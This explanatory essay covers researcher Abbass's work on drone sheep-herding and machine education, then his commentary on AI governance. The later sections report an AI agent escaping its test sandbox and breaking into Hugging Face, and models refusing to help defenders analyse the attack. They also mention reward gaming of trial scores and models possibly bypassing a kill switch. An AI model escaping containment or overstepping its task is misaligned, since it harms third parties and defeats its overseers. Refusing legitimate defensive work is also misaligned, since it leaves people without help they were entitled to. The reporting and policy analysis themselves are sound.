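Another approach is to plan the dog's movements. A dog can scatter the sheep if it passes too close on its way to the far side of the flock, so *Path Planning for Shepherding a Swarm in a Cluttered Environment using Differential Evolution* (2020) used evolutionary search to find a route that would leave them undisturbed. In *Planning-Assisted Context-Sensitive Autonomous Shepherding of Dispersed Robotic Swarms in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments* (2023), which was published in a journal in 2026, Liu, Singh and colleagues also planned the order in which the dog collects scattered groups of sheep. They treated the groups as cities in the travelling salesperson problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of places. The dog pushes the first group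 to the second, drives the combined group to the third, and continues until all the sheep are at the goal. A second planner finds paths around obstacles for both the dog and the sheep.

Liu and colleagues tested three versions with a single dog on 20 simulated cases, running each case 20 times. Averaging their results by type of case gives these success rates:

| Cases | Simple rule | Planned order only | Planned order and paths |
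|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles (6 cases) | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Obstacles, 20 or 50 sheep (7 cases) | 13% | 29% | 92% |
| Obstacles, 100 sheep (7 cases) | 3% | 23% | 51% |

Planning the paths produced most of the improvement among obstacles. A second dog helped even more in the hardest cases. With two dogs and full planning, every run succeeded in 19 of the 20 cases, including two in which a single dog had always failed.

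The comparison puts the simple rule at a disadvantage, though. These sheep noticed the dog only within 8 units and were drawn to each other only within 4, in an area usually 100 units across, so they were bound to form separate groups. Strömbom and colleagues had already identified such groups as a problem for their algorithm. Liu and colleagues also chose some of the planner's settings using six of the 20 test cases, so the planner might do less well on new cases.

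### A drone and twelve sheep

Simulated sheep react as programmed, so Yaxley, Joiner and Abbass (2021) ran a field trial to find out how real sheep respond to a drone, reported in *Drone approach parameters leading to lower stress sheep flocking and movement*. The trial used twelve Dorper sheep in small, changing flocks over two weeks in September 2019.

The drone started 200 metres away and approached until the flock bunched and began to move, or until it was 20 metres from the sheep. The researchers varied its height, speed and flight pattern. It either made only its own noise or also played a siren, a barking border collie, a motorbike or music. Testing every combination, including flock size, would have taken 405 runs, so the team selected 18 combinations and ran each three times, for 54 runs in total. Three sheep in each flock wore heart-rate monitors.

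Sound made the biggest difference. The sheep looked up when the drone was an average of 51 metres away if it made only its own noise, and a median of 82 metres away if it played a recording, but their heart rates were not significantly higher with the recording. Barking got them moving at an average of 64 metres and the siren at 36 metres, although their average heart rate was slightly higher with barking, at 164 beats per minute against 158. Yaxley and colleagues recommended approaching in level flight at 10 metres with the siren on, then switching to barking to start the drive.

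The sheep also got used to the drone. Their average heart rate as they began to move fell from 162 beats per minute in the first round to 142 in the third, compared with about 80 for a resting sheep. They tended to move off sooner, when the drone was more than 50 metres away instead of 34. This is encouraging because calmer animals might have started to ignore the drone.

Peak heart rates were consistently lower during the drone runs than when a dog or motorbike brought the sheep to the paddock. This is weak evidence that drones are gentler, because the trip to the paddock was a different task and the drone stopped as soon as the flock set off. Because of that early stop, the trial shows that a drone can start sheep moving, but not that it can steer them to a gate. No software decided where the drone should go. The findings are most useful for improving the simulations, in which sheep usually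 respond to a dog's position, not its noise.

In *Biologically Inspired Effectiveness Measures for Shepherding-Based guidance Systems* (2025), Yaxley, Joiner and Abbass set out measures for assessing such guidance and apply them to flocks of sheep, including flocks herded by a traditionally trained dog and shepherd. These measures would give engineers a standard for judging a drone.

### Giving commands

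A shepherd directs a dog with a few short commands. "Come-bye" sends it clockwise around the flock and "away to me" sends it anticlockwise. Long and colleagues describe this as a division of labour in which the handler decides what to do next and the dog works out how to do it.

In 2022, Abbass, Eleni Petraki and Robert Hunjet proposed JSwarm, a similarly compact language for swarms. They modelled it on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language from Australia's Northern Territory that has only three main verbs, meaning roughly "come", "go" and "do". Those three verbs cover much of what a shepherd needs to tell a dog. Abbass and his colleagues illustrated JSwarm with a worked shepherding example, so its value to a busy operator remains to be tested.

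### Teaching a machine to herd

Commands are useful only if the dog has the skills to carry them out. Engineers can program those skills by hand or let a machine learn them through reinforcement learning, where it improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Herding is hard to learn this way because a drone flying at random almost never herds anything, so a drone rewarded only when the whole flock is home may never receive a reward.

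Abbass's group works on machine education, which means designing a curriculum, lessons and assessments for a machine learner. Engineers often train a machine by giving it the whole task and a measure of success. In machine education, they also decide which skills make up the task, what order to teach them in and how to check that the machine has mastered each one.

Long and colleagues suggest borrowing from the rules of sheepdog trials, which already divide herding into separate skills. In the "outrun", for example, the dog circles behind the sheep without disturbing them, and in "shedding" it helps to separate some sheep from the rest. Judges award points for each skill. Long and colleagues propose using the trials as benchmarks and basing a machine's rewards on the points. Doing both would be risky, because a machine trained to maximise its points might find ways to score well without herding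 well, and a benchmark based on the same points would not reveal the problem.

In *Continuous Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Ground-Air Swarm Shepherding*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a simple curriculum of two lessons to train a drone to herd ground vehicles. In the collecting lesson, one vehicle started far from the others and the drone had to reach a point behind it. In the driving lesson, the drone had to reach a point behind the whole group. A separate neural network learned each skill, and the researchers then combined the two networks to carry out full missions.

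The trained drone did at least as well as the algorithm by Strömbom and colleagues. Its skills, learned in a small simulated area, also worked in a larger one and with real vehicles in an indoor test facility. However, the researchers supplied much of the solution. They took the division into collecting and driving from the existing algorithm and gave the networks the direction of the point to fly to. The drone learned how to get there, which is a much smaller achievement than discovering how to herd.

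In a 2022 study by Aya Hussein, Petraki, Sondoss Elsawah and Abbass, the machine had more to learn. According to Liu and colleagues, it had to learn both how to push a sheep to a destination and when to collect strays instead of driving the largest group. Hepworth and colleagues report that it outperformed the standard rule on every type of task.

A machine that has learned a skill may be able to teach it to another. In *Fusing Interpretable Knowledge of Neural Network Learning Agents For Swarm-Guidance*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2022) translated a trained network into "if … then" rules. The receiving machine tests the rules on its own task, keeps those that beat its existing ones and converts them back into part of its network. It can then practise the situations it still handles badly. On a shepherding task, this raised the success rate by 11% and required 14.5% more computation.

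People can inspect the rules before a machine adopts them, which would be hard with the raw numbers in a network. But each rule is a set of inequalities that can combine several measurements, so checking the rules requires an engineer.

Abbass wants to use machine education for more than herding. In *A model of symbiomemesis* (2021), he and his co-authors argued that a lasting partnership between people and machines requires both machine education and two-way communication. They wanted the curriculum to include ethics and trust as well as practical skills. Ethics and trust are much harder to teach this way than herding, because people disagree about which answers in ethics are correct, while anyone can see whether a flock has reached the gate.

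General AI models have since acquired a wide range of skills from vast amounts of data, without a human-designed lesson for each skill. This weakens the case for machine education where such data exist. However, records of drones herding animals or robots are scarce, and the sheep trial produced only 54 short runs. Simulators can generate as many more as needed, but a machine trained on them may learn the simulator's mistakes. Lessons also allow each skill to be assessed separately, which can help engineers find the one at fault when a mission fails.

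Their main disadvantage is that they can pass on their designers' assumptions. Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2018 simulation study in which a dog did better than the standard rule by targeting the sheep furthest from the goal instead of the one furthest from the flock. A drone that had learned only the two lessons by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues could not have discovered this, because the designers had already chosen which sheep it should chase.

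Abbass's recent work includes alternatives to fixed lessons. His website lists two 2025 papers written with Hussein and others, one on swarms that learn by imitating what they observe and the other on machine teaching under different levels of autonomy. It also lists *Thinking Swarms*, a 2025 book by Ng, Scholz and Abbass.

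## Abbass on the ethics and governance of AI

When a drone fails, engineers may be able to find what it learned badly and retrain it, but someone still has to answer for the damage. In 2019, Abbass raised the problem that in a military operation, this person may have only approved the AI's decision. The topics on Abbass's website include responsibility, accountability and safety in trusted autonomy, along with verification and validation. Verification checks that a machine meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the job. A drone that identifies vehicles as accurately as its contract requires would pass verification, but it would fail validation if nobody had thought to include ambulances. Both checks are harder when the machine keeps learning after testing.

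Abbass's concern with accountability is compatible with either supporting or opposing a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. His defence funding is not evidence of which he favours. Toby Walsh, another AI professor at UNSW, has long campaigned for a ban. A supporter of a ban could argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for an attack that a machine chose in a fraction of a second. An opponent could reply that the commander who deployed the weapon can be held responsible, provided the military tested it well and limited where it could operate.

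Outside defence, Abbass has commented on machines that people treat as persons or mistake for them. In October 2017, just after Saudi Arabia made the humanoid robot Sophia a citizen, he published an article on his concerns about the decision. The following May, Google demonstrated Duplex, software that makes phone calls in a convincingly human voice, and news outlets reported his view that it should introduce itself as a robot. This fits his account of trust, in which people need to know what another agent can do before they depend on it. For example, a restaurant employee who thinks a caller is human will expect the caller to notice a misunderstanding that software might miss.

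### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment during a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Abbass called the incident a "seismic shift in cybersecurity" in *OpenAI's models autonomously hacked a tech startup* (2026). He wanted AI companies to strengthen their guardrails, organisations to adopt new models faster, rivals to cooperate in a crisis, and countries to develop models unlike the dominant ones.

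Abbass thought this attack differed from ordinary hacking because the agent acted without human input. Vanessa Teague, a security researcher and adjunct professor at UNSW, partly agreed in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), a collection of comments by Australian academics. She was surprised that OpenAI's researchers had apparently caused a successful cyberattack without meaning to, but not greatly surprised that AI could devise one.

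Abbass also expects more sophisticated attacks. He says that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the best AI completed 80% of the steps needed to take over part of an external system, and 100% within four months. A score of 100% means that a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, but it does not measure how often the model would succeed against a network with active defenders.

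His description of the agent is more contentious. In a comment for the Science Media Centre, Abbass wrote that the AI had broken its task into its own subgoals and had acted in "self-interest". Albert Zomaya of the University of Sydney and Nishan Mills of La Trobe University objected to calling the agent "rogue", because it had no malicious motive and was pursuing a task it had been given. Zomaya added that OpenAI had removed some of the usual safety restrictions for the test. Walsh called OpenAI's language "unnecessarily alarmist" and said the agent had done what it was asked to do, though in a nefarious way. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that it had not really run amok.

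Abbass has a good case for calling the agent autonomous, because his 2018 definition of autonomy does not exclude an agent that pursues somebody else's goal. "Self-interest" is harder to defend, since the agent was trying to do better on a test that its developer had set. Abbass noted that OpenAI had described the goal as narrow, and he thought this narrowness had made the agent more persistent.

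Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering practices. Teague complained that the company's announcement contained no apology or offer to pay for the damage. But Abbass praised OpenAI and Hugging Face for investigating the breach together and wrote that at times like these "collaboration is more important than blame".

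That advice is sensible during an emergency, when the victim needs information that only the agent's developer has. It is less convincing afterwards, because a company that never pays for the harm its agents do has less reason to contain them. In aviation, where Abbass has done much of his work, accident investigators look for causes and courts separately decide who is liable. AI companies have no such arrangement. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland praised OpenAI for disclosing the breach but wanted rules requiring disclosure, since companies have strong incentives to keep such incidents quiet.

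### Guardrails and faster buying

Abbass wants to strengthen guardrails, but he called them a two-edged sword because they also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack, some refused because their safety controls treated the material as malicious. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

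"Guardrails" can mean either containment, which keeps an agent inside its test environment, or refusals, which stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. OpenAI could improve containment without making any defender's job harder, but stricter refusals would hinder defenders unless developers could reliably identify genuine security teams and give them wider access.

Noetel argued that the underlying fault lies in how companies train their models, and that stronger containment will not hold a model that is trying to escape. Abbass accepted part of this when he wrote that future threats will exploit security layers built against human attackers, however sophisticated those layers are. Under his 2019 formula, containment reduces a machine's opportunity to do harm but leaves its capability and intent unchanged. His call for stronger guardrails therefore also needs a proposal about training,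 which the article doesn't provide.

Abbass was also impressed by how quickly Hugging Face acted. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in June, and within four weeks Hugging Face had vetted it and put it to use. He thought this should be an eye-opener for organisations with long acquisition cycles, which include many defence departments. But Hugging Face specialises in AI models and can judge a new one much faster than a navy could. Four weeks is also a short time to learn how a model fails. Running it in-house keeps sensitive data inside the organisation but does not rule out hidden flaws. An organisation could get much of the benefit, at less risk, by vetting several backup models before it needs them.

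### Should countries build their own models?

Abbass urged countries without AI models of their own to learn "the value of being different". He wanted them to design new models that could help when the most advanced ones fail or attack. The same reasoning applies in machine learning, where combining neural networks works best if they make different mistakes. In 2005, Abbass co-wrote a chapter on diversity in such groups of networks.

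The benefit depends on how different the models are. Suppose two models each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same attack only 1% of the time, but if they have the same blind spots, the figure stays at 10%. Models from different owners or countries can still share blind spots, because developers use similar methods and sometimes the same data.

Abbass's example of a newcomer was Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which the Chinese company Moonshot had released the week before. But according to Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, the White House has accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. If a developer trains a model on a rival's output, the new model may inherit some of the rival's weaknesses.

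Hugging Face downloaded its backup model, which a company in another country had made, so the case is good evidence for keeping an independent model ready but weaker evidence for paying to develop one. The strongest reason to build one is that a foreign supplier or government might cut off access. Brendan Walker-Munro, a law lecturer at Southern Cross University, noted that in June the US government had ordered Anthropic to ban access to two of its models on national security grounds. An open-weight model stored on a country's own computers would keep working after such an order, but the country might still depend on foreign developers for the next version.

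A week before his article, Abbass commented on a related question for the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* to Australia's Office of AI, which the government set up on 15 July 2026. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the office's job is to coordinate work across government on a national AI standard and put it into law, including mandatory requirements for large data centres.

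Abbass welcomed the plan and described data centres as the foundation of today's data-driven AI. But he warned that Australia should not export its coal only to buy it back processed, unless there was evidence for doing so. By local processing he meant having the computing power, algorithms, trained people, suitable policies, a clear view of the economic benefits and public acceptance. He wanted standards to cover the whole supply chain, in which data centres are only one hub, and noted that not all AI depends on them.

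Other experts disagreed about how much of its own AI a country has to build. Anton van den Hengel of Adelaide University compared setting the terms for someone else's technology to being a tenant, and wanted the government to fund universities and companies to make Australian AI. Daniel Angus of Queensland University of Technology replied, in effect, that foreign companies already adapt their products to Australian law, so the country can govern AI without owning every part of it. Abbass's comment is closer to van den Hengel's position, but Abbass also demands evidence, which leaves room to buy from abroad where that works better.

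Cost is a serious obstacle. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering put the country's AI investment at just over A$300 million in five years, and said several comparable economies had committed more than ten times as much. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that Australia's economy was too small and the leaders too far ahead for home-grown frontier labs to be feasible, and recommended hosting AI infrastructure instead. However, a backup model would not have to match the leading ones on everything. A smaller model for cyber defence or military logistics would be more realistic, provided it was good enough to be useful in an emergency.

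### Shutdown powers

On the day Abbass's article appeared, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system that is out of control. The "switch" would be a set of technical measures that the company carries out. The bill also covers incident reporting and preserving forensic records. In August, Lieu's office published an account of an interview in which he urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year.

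UNSW lists a piece by Abbass called "AI Kill Switch Act - Responsible by Action" among his recent public opinions. The title alone doesn't make clear whether he supports or opposes the bill.

His 2019 criteria for assigning authority over a machine, especially the time available, suggest a way to test the bill. A federal order might work against a threat that builds over days. It would come too late if an agent could do its damage in minutes, so companies would also need automatic stops with conditions set in advance. These stops would need careful design, since an unnecessary shutdown could be dangerous if a hospital or an air traffic system relied on the model.

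The bill has other limits. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the government's power applies when a "deployed" system poses a risk of catastrophe. The July agent was still being tested, so a power limited to deployed systems might not have covered it. DW notes that the scheme would still need profit-driven companies to cooperate, and that models might one day be able to bypass a switch.

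Open-weight models are also a problem because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. This conflicts with Abbass's advice on backups. GLM 5.2 was valuable to Hugging Face partly because no outside company could block its work, but no outside company could block an attacker running the same model either.

### Extinction risk

Abbass called percentage predictions of AI doom "absolutely unscientific" in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), an AFP story published on 11 September. That week, the researcher Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, had put the risk of AI killing all humans at more than 10% over the next decade.

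Abbass is right that nobody can calculate such a figure the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, from records of many similar cases. Forecasters could reply that the number is still useful for expressing how worried they are, and that policymakers have to weigh unprecedented risks somehow. Rejecting the percentages does not show that the risk is small.

Abbass told AFP that the situation was "still controllable" and that people could manage it. This sounds calmer than his July article, in which he wrote that even OpenAI, with its understanding of its own models, had not been able to predict or contain the agent. The two statements are compatible if he meant that governments and companies can still control the technology's development, even when a developer loses control of a particular agent. Geo News reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in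 August and resumed under tighter controls, which supports that reading. But a company's voluntary pause is weak evidence that a government could impose one, especially when rivals are racing to get ahead.

Although Abbass thought AI could be controlled, he said governments should act and urged an "agile" approach to regulation as AI development speeds up. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who takes the extinction risk much more seriously, told AFP that current systems do not pose it and that human misuse is the greater danger in the next year or two. He wanted a licensing regime like those for aviation and medicine. Licensing requires developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, whereas an agile regulator could change the rules as evidence comes in. A government could do both by requiring a licence and regularly updating the tests for it, but it would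 still have to decide what to do with a powerful model that nobody yet knows how to test.
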